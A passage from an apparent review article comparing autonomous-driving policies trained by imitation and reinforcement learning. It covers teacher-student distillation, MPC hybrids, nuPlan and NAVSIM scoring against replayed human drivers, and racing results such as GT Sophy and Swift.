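| Source of the training examples | Misses with three cameras | Misses with eight cameras |
|---|---|---|
| IDM only | 10.2% | 10.3% |
| IDM-MOBIL only | 30.2% | 28.9% |
| PDM-Closed only | 8.5% | 7.4% |
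| A random planner for each scene | 6.3% | 6.2% |
| The best planner for each type of situation | 6.4% | 6.0% |

Students learned better from three teachers than from one, but choosing carefully among the teachers was hardly better than choosing at random. The random mixture was the same size as the others, so the improvement did not come from extra data. It may have come from variety, since even random choice gives the student some examples from a planner suited to each type of situation.

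None of this shows that the student drives faster or more safely than a planner, because the test is open-loop and uses the planners' own paths as the targets. The selection also favours caution, because avoiding collisions counts for 35% of the planners' ranking score and progress for only 5%. For some types of situation, such as stopping behind another car, even the best planner scored below 0.3 out of 1. The researchers removed runs with collisions or off-road driving before training, but a planner can avoid both and still waste time.

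### When the training mixture changes the driver's character

Noguchi and Yamamoto (2025), in *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL*, varied the drivers that collected the training data but kept the same expert. Their student uses offline reinforcement learning, meaning it learns only from a fixed set of past drives and their rewards.

The expert is a program. For each position of the car, it finds the two nearest points on a human driver's recorded path and blends the human's trajectories from those points. Unlike a plain recording, the blended trajectory gives the student something to follow after it strays from the human's path. The student earns more reward the closer it stays to the blended trajectory, and loses reward for collisions and for leaving the road or route.

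The past drives came from cloned policies with random noise added to their plans, from a policy that chose every action at random, or from mixtures of these. Noguchi and Yamamoto trained students on 21 such datasets and tested them in 137 ordinary scenes and 20 scenes with a sudden hazard, such as a car approaching head-on. The table compares three of the students with a policy trained by imitation alone.

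| Training data | Route completed, ordinary scenes | Collisions, ordinary scenes | Collisions, hazard scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 34% | 73% | 66% |
| Clone with moderate noise and clone with strong noise | 47% | 51% | 28% |
| Clone with moderate noise and random actions | 72% | 36% | 75% |
| Six equal parts: two types of clone, three noise levels each | 68% | 38% | 59% |

The researchers call the student taught by the two noisy clones "safety-focused" and the student trained partly on random actions "efficiency-focused." These labels fit the hazard scenes, where the safety-focused student slowed down and steered around a stationary car, while the efficiency-focused student swerved into the oncoming lane. In ordinary scenes, however, the efficiency-focused student had fewer collisions. Because a collision ends the run, part of its lead in route completion may come from crashing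 less often.

The safety-focused student and the student of the six-part mixture both beat the imitation baseline on all three measures, but they accelerated and braked more abruptly, so neither result is a Pareto improvement if comfort counts. The baseline is also only another learned policy. The human drivers behind the artificial expert had completed these routes, while every student in the table collided in more than a third of the ordinary scenes. Changing the mixture changed which mistakes the students made, but none of them drove nearly as well as the human drivers.

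### Adding learning to model predictive control

Model predictive control predicts the next few seconds, calculates the best plan for them, carries out the first step and then plans again. It needs no teacher, so here it serves as a reference driver. It is weaker in traffic because it usually predicts other cars' movements without accounting for how they will react to its own.

*Combining Reinforcement Learning with Model Predictive Control for On-Ramp Merging* (Lubars, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) studies a car that must join a motorway where the gaps are often too small unless another driver brakes. The model predictive controller tends to wait. A reinforcement learning policy learned to rely on other cars making room, so it merged sooner and more smoothly, but it sometimes crashed.

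The researchers then combined the policy and the controller. At each step, a program predicts where the policy would take the car. The controller takes over if the predicted path comes within 10 cm of another car or leads to a position from which the controller can't find a safe way to continue. It also takes over if its own plan is faster and smoother. They tested every driver in 4,000 merges per traffic type. The times below cover only successful merges.

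| Test traffic | Policy's training traffic | Controller alone | Policy alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | The same | 29.8 s, no crashes | 25.0 s, 0.2% crashes | 28.8 s, no crashes |
| Fast | The same | 14.5 s, no crashes | 13.7 s, 0.2% crashes | 14.4 s, no crashes |
| Heavy | Lighter | 29.8 s, no crashes | 23.3 s, 21% crashes | 24.7 s, 0.2% crashes |
| Heavy | Faster | 29.8 s, no crashes | 23.8 s, 85% crashes | 24.4 s, no crashes |
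| Fast | Slower | 14.5 s, no crashes | 15.3 s, 19% crashes | 15.5 s, no crashes |

In all five types of traffic that the policy had trained in, the combination was faster and smoother than the controller and had no crashes. These are Pareto improvements on the reported measures, although the combination saved only 0.05 seconds in fast traffic. In unfamiliar traffic, it prevented nearly all of the policy's crashes, but it was a second slower than the controller in one case and crashed a few times in two others, while the controller never did.

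The safety measure counts a merge that misses another car by 20 cm as safe, and nothing records how hard the other driver had to brake. The policy saves time by relying on other drivers to make room, so at least part of the gain probably comes at their expense.

*Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios via Coupled Model Predictive Control* (Rahmani, Körpe and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods differently. A learned policy chooses a target speed, and the controller computes the steering and acceleration. If a collision appears close, a fixed rule replaces the target speed with a plan to stop. The rule also applies during training, so the policy learns to work with it.

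The researchers ran 1,000 trips at junctions without signals at each of three traffic levels. Across all 3,000 trips, the learned addition raised the success rate from 76.6% to 81.6% and lowered the collision rate from 23.1% to 18.2%. The advantage was smaller in the densest traffic, where the collision rate fell from 36.4% to 32.2%, a difference just short of statistical significance.

With the controller alone, only 0.3% of trips ended in a timeout or off the road, compared with 0.2% with learning, so nearly all of the extra successes were avoided collisions. These figures give little support to Rahmani and colleagues' suggestion that the controller alone is sometimes too cautious and runs out of time. Learning clearly improved safety, but there is no evidence either way on speed, because success required only reaching the destination within 13 seconds and the paper gives no travel times.

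The researchers then tested the controller with and without the learned policy on motorway merging, which the policy had never practised. With one or two other vehicles, both versions succeeded every time. With four, the version with learning succeeded in 83.3% of trips and collided in the other 16.7%, compared with 87.8% and 12.2% for the controller alone, a statistically significant difference. Rahmani and colleagues think that speed choices suited to junctions disrupted the controller's search for a gap. The controller still helped, since a policy that also did its own steering left the road on every merging trip. But the controller could also follow a badly chosen target speed, and the braking rule did not prevent every collision.

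### Saving fuel without seeing the traffic ahead

A student may also need to match a teacher that has better information. Kreidieh, Fu and Bayen (2022), in *Learning energy-efficient driving behaviors by imitating experts*, tried this with stop-and-go waves, in which small changes in speed grow as they pass from car to car. The teacher is given the speed of the traffic further down the road and drives at that speed, so it doesn't speed towards a queue and then have to brake. Researchers have also tried this kind of traffic smoothing with real cars.

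The student's only inputs are its car's speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them, plus five earlier readings of each. It learned by DAgger in a simulation of a mile of motorway in Los Angeles, where automated cars made up 5% of the traffic. The results are averages over five training runs.

| Automated cars | Fuel economy | Average change of speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 mpg | 0.604 m/s² |
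| Teacher | 34.5 mpg | 0.242 m/s² |
| Student | 34.4 mpg | 0.240 m/s² |

Without the earlier readings, the student's fuel economy was about the same, but its average change of speed was 15% higher. A few seconds of earlier local readings evidently made up for much of the missing information about the road ahead.

The researchers also had to change the teacher. The original teacher never closed a large gap, because it always drove at the speed of the traffic ahead. Its corrections therefore didn't help the student catch up after falling behind by mistake, and the student learned to leave long gaps. Other drivers then changed lanes, which made the waves in neighbouring lanes worse. The revised teacher speeds up when the gap is too long.

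The teacher and the student both saved fuel, but they also reduced the number of cars that got through by about 2%. The study shows that a student can match a better-informed teacher on fuel use, but it provides no evidence on safety because it reports no data on collisions or near-collisions for either driver.

### What scripted traffic leaves untested

The rules for the other cars partly determine these results. In the merging study by Lubars and colleagues, the other cars brake to avoid a collision, which rewards a policy for pushing in. In the simulated junctions used by Rahmani and colleagues, the other cars never brake to avoid a collision, so some crashes are unavoidable. Real drivers vary between these extremes. They may also change their behaviour once they learn that an automated car always gives way, which no fixed rule can reproduce.

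A policy can also learn behavior that works only in traffic like the traffic it trained in. The reward-trained policy of Lubars and colleagues crashed in 0.55% of merges in its training traffic, but in 85% when the other cars drove at 7 m/s instead of 11 m/s, with the same time between them. Kreidieh and colleagues found a milder version of this problem. Their student fell further behind its teacher when they made large changes to how the simulated humans accelerated or changed lanes.

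Most of these drivers also receive exact positions and speeds from the simulator. Lubars and colleagues assumed perfect knowledge of every car within 125 metres to study planning alone. In CARLA, Renz and colleagues' student lost its advantage over its teacher when it had to rely on sensors. A policy that leaves 10 cm between cars has far less room for sensing errors.

Even 4,000 merges without a crash are weak evidence of safety, because the true crash rate could still be about one in 1,300 merges. At that rate, a commuter who merges twice a day would crash roughly every two years.

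## Benchmarks built on recorded human driving

Recordings of real traffic show the path a person drove through each scene, so they provide a human driver to compare a policy with. A simulator with scripted traffic does not. Some policies now score higher than the human driver on nuPlan and NAVSIM, two benchmarks built from such recordings. Most policies tested on these benchmarks learned from human driving, so the human is their teacher. A few learned from a reward, or from a teacher trained on one, and for those the human is only a reference driver.

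### nuPlan and the replayed human

nuPlan draws on more than 1,500 hours of driving in Las Vegas, Pittsburgh, Boston and Singapore. Each test starts from a recorded moment and runs in closed loop for 15 seconds. The standard test set, Val14, has 1,118 scenes of 14 common types. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines at-fault collisions, time to collision, progress and comfort with checks on speed limits, driving direction and staying on the road.

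In non-reactive mode, the other vehicles follow their recorded paths regardless of what the tested car does. In reactive mode, the car-following program IDM drives most of them, so they brake for whatever is in front. Everyone else still follows the recording.

The human's score comes from log replay, in which a program drives the simulated car along the path the human took. *DriveZero* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, gives log replay a score of 93.5 on Val14 in non-reactive mode but 80.3 in reactive mode. On a smaller set of hard scenes, the score falls from 86.0 in non-reactive mode to 68.8 in reactive mode.

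The drop occurs because the replayed car can't brake in response to other cars. Suppose that the car in front originally pulled away from a junction after two seconds and the human followed. If IDM makes the front car wait four seconds, the replayed car still sets off at its recorded time and hits it. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the reactive score of a similar replay, which got 99.3 for progress but only 85.7 for avoiding at-fault collisions. A human driver would have avoided most of those crashes by slowing down.

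A policy can therefore beat the replayed human in reactive mode without being a better driver. The clearest evidence comes from Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMLP*, who trained a policy by reinforcement learning to do nothing except stay close to the human. Its reward at each step is

r = a · exp(−b · d / m) + (1 − a) · exp(−c · |v − v_H|)

where d is the distance between the car and the human's recorded position at that moment, m is how far the human moved during the step, v and v_H are the two speeds, and a, b and c are constants. A tiny addition to m prevents division by zero when the human is stationary. A run ends with a fixed penalty if the car crashes, leaves the road or strays too far from the recording.

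They compared this reward with three other ways of training the same network: behaviour cloning, AIRL and a method that followed BC-SAC. AIRL is a form of inverse reinforcement learning that infers a reward from the human's driving. BC-SAC, a 2023 method, alternates between cloning human drivers and reinforcement learning with safety rewards, so that the reward mainly corrects what cloning gets wrong. The last row of the table is the replay score from *DriveZero*.

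| Driver | Val14, non-reactive | Val14, reactive |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 53.6 | 32.4 |
| Reward inferred from the human's driving (AIRL) | 51.7 | 58.7 |
| Cloning with safety rewards, as in BC-SAC | 77.2 | 78.1 |
| Reward for staying close to the human | 90.4 | 86.5 |
| Replayed human | 93.5 | 80.3 |

The policy trained only to imitate the human driver beats the human by six points in reactive mode but trails by three in non-reactive mode. Better goals can't explain its lead in reactive mode, because it had no goal beyond imitation. Unlike the recording of the human's driving, though, the policy observes the traffic at every step and can respond to it.

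In the rest of the table, adding a reward to cloning, which is BC-SAC's basic idea, more than doubled the reactive score, but training in closed loop with a reward for closeness did better. AIRL was unstable in training and scored well below both. None of the methods scored within three points of the human in the mode that is fair to the human.

### Policies trained by reward alone

Four policies that learned without human demonstrations outscore the replayed human by more than eight points in reactive mode. GigaFlow and TerraZero learned by self-play, driving among copies of themselves. GigaFlow drove 1.6 billion simulated kilometres on synthetic maps. TerraZero trained on real maps with invented hazards added, such as roadworks, crashed vehicles and jaywalking pedestrians. CaRL learned from a simple reward over many simulated drives. The fourth policy, DriveRL, is the teacher in *DriveZero*.

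DriveRL practised in 922,703 scenes from nuPlan, which supplied only starting positions and goals. In half of the simulated worlds, the other vehicles replayed their recorded paths, and in the other half IDM drove them. A few of the cars in front braked to a halt without warning. The policy receives the exact positions of nearby road users, the map, the traffic lights and two goal points, and it chooses how quickly to change the car's acceleration and steering. While a run continues, its reward at each step is

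r = h + g + (q₁ · q₂ · … · q₆) / 110

The penalty h is −1 for a collision and about −2 for leaving the road, depending on speed. The bonus g for reaching a goal is 0.5, given once. The six values of q lie between 0 and 1 and measure lane keeping, distance from the centre line, distance from the kerb, comfort, time to collision and compliance with the speed limit. Because the six values are multiplied together, a good value for one can't make up for a very bad value for another.

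A run has 110 steps, so flawless driving from start to finish earns 1 point, and one collision loses the same amount. No term rewards speed directly. Arriving sooner increases the policy's return only because training discounts future rewards by 1% per step. At five steps a second, a goal reached two seconds later is worth about 10% less.

The policy can also search for a better action while driving. It proposes up to 63 alternatives to its preferred action and evaluates each by simulating five steps and adding an estimate of the reward after that. It switches only if an alternative is better by a set margin. The search raised the average score over three test sets and both modes from 93.0 to 93.6, but made no difference on the hard scenes in reactive mode.

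The table compares the drivers on Val14 in reactive mode. The DriveRL figures are from *DriveZero* and were measured without the search. The other figures are from Wu and colleagues.

| Driver | Score | Progress | Avoiding at-fault collisions | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed human | 82.1 | 99.3 | 85.7 | 80.8 |
| PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner | 92.1 | 90.3 | 97.9 | 93.8 |
| CaRL | 90.6 | 91.3 | 97.1 | 92.3 |
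| GigaFlow | 93.8 | 93.6 | 98.4 | 93.8 |
| TerraZero | 94.2 | 92.9 | 99.0 | 95.6 |
| DriveRL | 94.3 | 93.8 | 98.6 | 95.8 |

None of these policies makes more progress than the human. Their lead comes entirely from the safety columns, where the replay is weakest. The human's 99.3 suggests that nuPlan measures progress against the distance the human covered. If the scale stops at 100, the score would not reflect a faster policy's advantage. Either way, these results provide no evidence of greater efficiency.

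In non-reactive mode, which is fairer to the human, DriveRL leads by only 1.6 points on Val14, 4.0 on the hard scenes and 0.5 on a random selection. Some of that lead may come from obeying speed limits, since the replayed human loses points for speeding. This mode is still unfair to the policy, because the replayed traffic moves as if the car were where the human originally drove it. A fair comparison would need a person driving in the simulator.

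The ranking of the policies is also uncertain. *TerraZero* reports 90.6 for CaRL and *DriveZero* reports 93.1 on the same test, a difference several times larger than the gaps between the top three policies.

The nuPlan score also does not count red-light violations. In a separate experiment with fewer processors, the Xiaomi researchers trained a policy with an added reward for obeying red lights. In scenes where the human driver had obeyed the lights, the policy's violation rate fell from 3.9% to 2.0%, but its nuPlan score fell in all six tests, by 1.2 to 3.1 points. DriveRL's published scores come from a version trained without that reward, and they would have been lower with it.

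High scores on ordinary scenes do not carry over to rare ones. InterPlan modifies nuPlan scenes to include accidents, roadworks and oncoming traffic during an overtaking manoeuvre. TerraZero scored 70.9 on InterPlan's 80 scenes, the highest of any planner in the comparison but 23 points below its score on Val14. On a larger set of 335 such scenes, it scored 95.5 for avoiding at-fault collisions but only 67.1 for progress, so it failed mostly by not getting through the scene.

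TerraZero's balance between speed and caution is also adjustable. The policy takes its reward weights as an input, and Wu and colleagues set them separately for each benchmark without retraining the policy. A comparison with a human therefore partly reflects the weights they chose.

### The PDM score

NAVSIM takes its scenes from nuPlan but scores a single plan for the next four seconds. Its Predictive Driver Model score, or PDM score, combines five components. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* gives the formula as

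PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 · TTC + 5 · EP + 2 · C) / 12

NC stands for no at-fault collision and DAC for drivable-area compliance, which means staying on the road. Each is 1 if the plan passes and 0 if it fails, although some failures get a value in between. TTC is time to collision, EP is the car's progress and C is comfort. Published tables show all scores multiplied by 100.

A plan that passes every check and gets 0.8 for progress has a total score of (5 + 4 + 2) / 12, or about 92 out of 100. If the same plan comes too close to another car and fails the time-to-collision check, it scores 50. If it causes a collision, it scores 0, however far it would have travelled.

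### A camera student that outscores the human

DriveZero, the student in the Xiaomi report of the same name, drives from four cameras. It learned from about 100,000 recorded moments, each with camera images and the exact positions of all road users. For each moment, DriveRL drove from the recorded position for four seconds while the other road users followed the recording, and DriveRL's path became the student's training target. The student never practised in a simulator or received the human driver's path as a target.

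The student proposes 64 paths at once. Training moves only the closest proposal towards the teacher's path, so the others can represent different manoeuvres. A second part of the network learns to predict the components of the PDM score for each proposal. At test time, the student chooses the path with the highest predicted total, so it directly optimises an estimate of the score NAVSIM uses to rank it.

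The recordings contain one path per scene, but a teacher that receives goals can produce others. The researchers changed the goal and the matching navigation command, for example from going straight to turning, and had DriveRL drive the same scene again. They call this goal augmentation. For the best version of the student, they also added 237,000 simulated scenes. It scores 95.3, compared with 94.8 for the human.

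| Component | Human | Best student | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 87.5 | 92.5 | +2.1 |
| Time to collision | 100 | 97.3 | −1.1 |
| Comfort | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 100 | 99.2 | −0.4 together with the next row |
| Staying on the road | 100 | 99.4 | |
| Total | 94.8 | 95.3 | +0.5 |

The student's total is higher even though all three of its safety scores are lower. Each added point of progress or time to collision raises the total by 5/12, or about 0.42 points. Each added point of collision avoidance raises it by about 0.96, because avoiding one more crash per 100 scenes replaces a zero with a typical score of 96. So 2.3 more points of progress offset one extra at-fault collision per 100 scenes, a trade that would be unacceptable on a road. The student's collision-avoidance score of 99.2 means that at least one plan in 125 led to an at-fault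 collision within four seconds.

The collision penalty in the table looks too small for this rate because a plan that hits another car usually fails on time to collision too, and the time-to-collision row already includes part of the penalty.

The same overlap explains why the published averages don't reproduce the published total of 95.3. The weighted part of the student's score is (5 · 97.3 + 5 · 92.5 + 2 · 99.9) / 12 = 95.7, and multiplying this by 0.992 and 0.994 gives 94.4. NAVSIM multiplies within each scene before averaging, as CARLA does with its driving score.

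If nine of ten plans are perfect and the tenth hits a car, and therefore also fails on time to collision, the correct average is 90. Calculating the score from component averages instead gives 86.3. Those averages are 90 for collisions, 90 for time to collision and 100 for the rest, so the weighted part is 95.8, which is then multiplied by 0.9. The result is too low because this method counts the crash twice, in the collision average and in the time-to-collision average.

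The student's total score is 0.43 points below the weighted part. If every failure counted as zero, between 0.8% and 1.4% of its plans failed on collisions or road area, and those plans must have averaged only about 31 to 54 on the weighted part, compared with about 96 for the others. Most of them probably also failed on time to collision or made little progress.

### What the human's score measures

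The human driver probably scores exactly 100 on three safety measures because the benchmark excludes scenes in which the human scored poorly. Real drivers sometimes follow too closely, and errors in the recorded positions can make a safe pass look like a contact. If a benchmark excluded every scene in which the human scored below 80, for example, the human would automatically score 100 on all three measures, because failing time to collision alone limits the score to 58.

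That would make the student's safety deficit look larger than it is, since nobody removed the scenes where the student failed. It would also mean a policy can at best equal the human on safety. With comfort at 99.9, almost the only way to outscore the human is to make more progress.

The progress scale puts the human driver at a disadvantage. It seems to be set by the progress of one planner, PDM-Closed, which scores 99.9 for progress on the same scenes and 100 in both stages of NAVSIM's harder test. The human's score of 87.5 is not the percentage of a trip completed. PDM-Closed scores only 94.6 for avoiding at-fault collisions, so its progress is a doubtful guide to how far a careful driver should get in four seconds.

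*DriveZero* illustrates the student's advantage with scenes in which the human hesitates or stays stopped although the road ahead is clear. The researchers selected these scenes. Some of the delays may have been pointless, but a four-second test can't show whether the human was letting someone pass, waiting for a passenger or responding to something outside the recording. The replayed traffic moves as it did when the human waited, so it can't show what would have happened if the car had moved.

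### The student compared with its own teacher

The comparison with DriveRL avoids most of these problems, because the benchmark scores both drivers the same way and neither had its failures filtered out.

| Driver | Avoiding at-fault collisions | Staying on the road | Time to collision | Progress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveRL, the teacher | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 91.5 | 95.8 |
| Student | 99.0 | 99.2 | 96.0 | 93.1 | 94.8 |
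| Student with simulated scenes | 99.2 | 99.4 | 97.3 | 92.5 | 95.3 |

Both students make more progress than their teacher but are less safe on every measure. The better one loses about four times as many points as the teacher to at-fault collisions and three times as many to short times to collision. The CARLA students showed the same pattern. The simulated scenes made the student safer but reduced its progress by 0.6 points.

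The student's extra progress probably doesn't come from the teacher. The Xiaomi researchers trained three smaller students that differed only in the paths they copied.

| Paths copied | Avoiding at-fault collisions | Time to collision | Progress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 98.8 | 95.3 | 92.0 | 93.9 |
| DriveRL | 98.6 | 95.3 | 91.6 | 93.6 |
| DriveRL with goal augmentation | 99.2 | 96.3 | 91.8 | 94.4 |

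The student that copied the human scores 92.0 for progress, 4.5 points more than the human and about the same as the students of DriveRL. All three students have a part of the network that selects among 64 paths by predicted PDM score, which is the likely source of the gain. The NAVSIM version of TransFuser, which only copies human paths, scores 79.2 for progress, well below the human.

Copying the reward-trained teacher worked slightly worse than copying the human until the researchers added extra goals, which improved safety more than progress. They rightly note that they couldn't add goals to the human paths, because nobody recorded what the human would have done with another destination. Even so, the comparison changes both the teacher and the variety of examples. Replacing the image network with a general-purpose one of the same size had about as large an effect, lowering the score by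 0.5 points. These differences are small, and the researchers report no figures for variation between training runs.

The order of teacher and student reverses on NAVSIM's harder test, where the student with simulated scenes scores 57.1 and its teacher, DriveRL, scores 55.6. In the second stage, where the car starts from positions off the human's path, the student is better at staying on the road (95.6 against 92.0) and about equal on collisions (94.6 against 94.4), but it is less efficient, with a much lower progress score (76.2 against 89.1). Much of the student's lead comes from a comfort measure on which DriveRL scores only 11 in that stage.

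### Other camera students of reward-trained teachers

Three other projects trained students to drive from camera images without rewarding them directly. In one of them, *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) first used self-play to train a teacher that received exact positions as input. The student then drove every car in a simulator called Gigapixel, which draws road users as plain boxes, and the teacher labelled each state with a path, as in DAgger. Finally, they adapted the student's image-processing part to real photographs.

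In HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that reconstructs realistic camera views from recordings, a student that learned from self-play and outputs a single path completed 49.2% of its routes on average, compared with 40.5% for the same network trained on human paths. For versions that score several candidate paths, the figures were 50.1% and 49.8%, so the advantage of learning from self-play almost disappeared. This fits the results of the three small DriveZero students.

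*TerraTransfer* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a student policy directly with its teacher. The student reuses the decision-making part of a self-play policy and learns only to turn camera images into the internal signals that this part takes as input. It learns this from about 51 hours of images paired with exact positions. On 88 HUGSIM scenes, the student's combined score was 0.490, compared with 0.520 for the teacher. The student matched the teacher on the easier scenes but scored lower on the hard ones (0.560 against 0.639).

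This student came close to its teacher but did not surpass it, and its training method makes that unlikely. The teacher was shown other cars only as moving boxes, so it never learned to respond to brake lights or hand signals. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that their student therefore misses these cues, although its cameras can capture them.

*OPTED* reports a larger gap. It uses AlpaSim, a test that also reconstructs real scenes and replays the recorded traffic. A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays more than four metres from the human driver's path. Otherwise, the scene earns full marks once the car has covered 80% of the route. The teacher scored 64.8% and drove 0.78 km between infractions. Its two camera students scored 41.8% and 37.1%, with 0.43 and 0.25 km between infractions.

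Both students had improved considerably, from 26.5% and 3.9%. However, the better student's share of scenes with an at-fault collision rose from 10% to 23%, while the distance it drove between such collisions stayed about the same. It had learned to stay on the road, so it drove far enough to meet more traffic.

The table gives the scores from the *OPTED* comparison, mentioned earlier, of teachers with and without a memory of past events. In that experiment, teachers and students received the same exact positions.

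| Teacher | Teacher's score | Teacher's km per infraction | Student's score | Student's km per infraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, reward for the goal | 97.4% | 2.66 | 96.6% | 1.75 |
| Memory, reward for steady progress | 97.7% | 3.74 | 96.8% | 2.08 |
| No memory, reward for steady progress | 93.3% | 3.17 | 93.0% | 2.86 |

The second teacher was the best on both measures, but its student covered 27% less distance between infractions than the student of the teacher without memory. *OPTED* concludes that the higher-scoring teacher produced the weaker student. That is true for infractions, and also for comfort, because the students of the teachers with memory drove far more jerkily. But those students were almost four points ahead on the scene score, which gives credit for progress. Whether they were weaker therefore depends on how much progress matters compared with infractions.

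The same experiment includes a policy that first cloned human drivers and then trained on the reward used for the teacher without memory. It scored 93.9% and drove 3.47 km between infractions, slightly better than that teacher on both counts. The teacher is only a reference driver here, because it did not teach this policy. The differences behind the apparent Pareto improvement are also about as large as the variation between training runs. The policy needed 22 million practice drives, compared with 160,000 for the student that copied the teacher.

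### Whether the scores predict closed-loop driving

The student's half-point lead over the human would matter more if a higher NAVSIM score reliably meant better closed-loop driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* compares the published scores of eight policies on NAVSIM and on Bench2Drive, the set of short CARLA routes. The two rankings agree well, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Of the NAVSIM score's components, progress predicts the Bench2Drive driving score best (0.83) and collision avoidance predicts it worst (0.45).

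This doesn't show that progress matters more than avoiding crashes. The collision scores of the eight policies all lie between 97.8 and 99.5, so there is little variation to base a prediction on. With so few policies, a correlation of 0.45 is also compatible with anything from a weak negative relationship to a strong positive one. The driving score also rewards completing the route, so it favours policies that keep moving.

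SafeDrive had the best safety scores of the eight policies on NAVSIM and ranked third overall, but it came fifth on Bench2Drive. The study attributes the lower rank to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful, because the study also says it used a version of the driving score that leaves those penalties out. SafeDrive may still have lost points by getting stuck or running out of time.

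Agreement between two combined scores is weak evidence of how a policy handles particular dangers. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, tested whether six published policies respond to pedestrians. They edited the pedestrian out of real camera images and compared each policy's plans with and without the person. In 787 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian visible would have passed within a metre of them. Seeing the pedestrian changed the plan by at least half a metre and added at least half a metre of clearance in only 15 of these cases (1.9%).

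A policy's rank on NAVSIM or on an older open-loop benchmark was at best weakly related to how it behaved near pedestrians in a new location. One policy kept its distance mainly because it planned to drive only half as far as the human did, which looks the same as giving way in a collision score. The pedestrian test was itself open-loop, so a policy might still have braked a moment later. The researchers also set many of the speeds artificially because the recorded cars were often stationary. None of the six policies was DriveZero, but five had trained at least partly on data from NAVSIM or nuPlan.

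DriveZero also reports a closed-loop test of the student that outscored the human on NAVSIM. In HUGSIM, without any training for that simulator, the student completed 54.5% of its routes on average, more than any other policy in the comparison. That average includes extreme scenes in which other cars may deliberately hit the tested one, but even on the easy scenes the student completed only 87.5%. No human drove these routes in the simulator, so the size of the gap to a human is unknown, though a competent driver would probably finish nearly all of the easy ones.

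## Racing experiments

Unnecessary delays are easier to identify in racing than in NAVSIM's recordings of human driving, where it is often unclear whether a driver's hesitation served a purpose. Every racing driver is trying to finish quickly, so lap time is a clear measure of efficiency. Researchers can assess safety by counting crashes, contacts and penalties.

Racing results are limited evidence about road driving. Races have no pedestrians or oncoming cars, and most drivers know the track in advance. A driver who overtakes in a race takes a place from someone else, and on a road, similar behavior could leave other road users worse off. Race rules also tolerate some contact, and the only consequence of a crash in a simulator is a lost race, so a policy that crashes occasionally can still be the best racer.

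### Gran Turismo Sophy

*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) presents GT Sophy, a policy for the PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport. GT Sophy learned by reinforcement learning alone, so the champions it raced are reference drivers rather than teachers. Its reward rose when it made progress along the track or gained ground on nearby opponents, and fell when it left the track, hit a wall or touched another car. The penalty for running into the car ahead grew with the square of the difference in speed, so a bump at 10 m/s drew 100 times the penalty of one at 1 m/s. CARLA's driving score, by contrast, penalises both equally.

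Fair driving was harder to turn into a reward. Race stewards judge fault from the context, but the game records only that two cars touched. The researchers tried to assign blame automatically, but test drivers and stewards found the resulting policies much too aggressive. For the final races, the researchers penalised every collision regardless of fault, with extra penalties for those that stewards would probably consider unacceptable. On Sarthe, the fastest track, raising the general penalty made the policy drive too cautiously, so they added a separate penalty there for unsporting collisions, such as sideswiping an opponent on a straight.

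In time trials on 2 July 2021, GT Sophy beat three leading players, each on a different track, by 0.2 to 1.8 seconds a lap. GT Sophy responds in about 30 milliseconds and a professional athlete in 200 to 250. Versions retrained with delays of up to 250 milliseconds still lapped one of the tracks faster than the best human, so quick reactions don't explain its lead. One champion, Igor Fraga, braked later than GT Sophy in most of the difficult corners but then couldn't take them as fast.

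In traffic, however, four human drivers beat four copies of GT Sophy by 86 points to 70 on the same day. GT Sophy's team won the rematch on 21 October by 104 points to 52. Before the rematch, Wurman and colleagues improved the training, enlarged the network, chose a better mix of opponents and made what they call small modifications to some inputs and rewards. They don't list the reward changes, so it's unclear whether a new treatment of contact led to the win.

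Their later tests do show that both the penalties and the training opponents affected how the policy raced. Removing parts of the collision penalty made it much more aggressive. Training only against the game's built-in drivers also made it too aggressive, while training against aggressive opponents made it less competitive. Training the policy only against copies of itself was also inadequate, because a human may brake slightly earlier for a corner than a copy would, and a policy not trained for this will hit the human's car from behind.

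The October race at Sarthe had the most incidents. GT Sophy's team received two penalties for excessive contact, and the human team received one penalty and two warnings. These numbers are too small to show which team drove more safely. A crash can also have little effect on the result. In the same race, the GT Sophy car that started first collided with a human driver, slid off the track and fell to last place, but still won.

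### Drone racing against champion pilots

In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) raced a real drone against three champion pilots. Their system, Swift, flies using only its own camera and motion sensors. It learned in a simulator that the researchers had corrected with data from real flights, and it was rewarded for making progress towards the next gate and keeping that gate in view. The pilots, who are again reference drivers, had a week to practise on the track.

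Swift won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time, 17.5 seconds for three laps, compared with 18.0 for the best human. Of its ten losses, four involved a collision with the opponent, four involved a collision with a gate, and two happened because Swift was slower. It lost 32% of its races through collisions, but with so few races the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 54%. Kaufmann and colleagues don't break down the pilots' 15 losses this way, so the results don't show who crashed more.

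Swift and the human pilots handled risk differently. A pilot with a clear lead can slow down to avoid a crash. Swift has no information about its opponent's position and always flies to minimize its expected time, so it may risk too much when ahead. Part of its lower average lap time in practice and races therefore comes from laps on which the humans chose not to fly as fast as they could. Swift also reacts faster, in 40 milliseconds compared with about 220 for expert pilots, though its camera delivers only a quarter as many images per second as theirs.

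### A better goal or a better optimizer

*Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) examines why reinforcement learning does so well in drone racing. The experiment compared reinforcement learning with two forms of optimal control, which uses a mathematical model of the drone to calculate the best commands. One form computes the fastest possible trajectory in advance, including where the drone should be at each moment, and then tracks it. The other follows a precomputed path but adjusts its timing during the flight.

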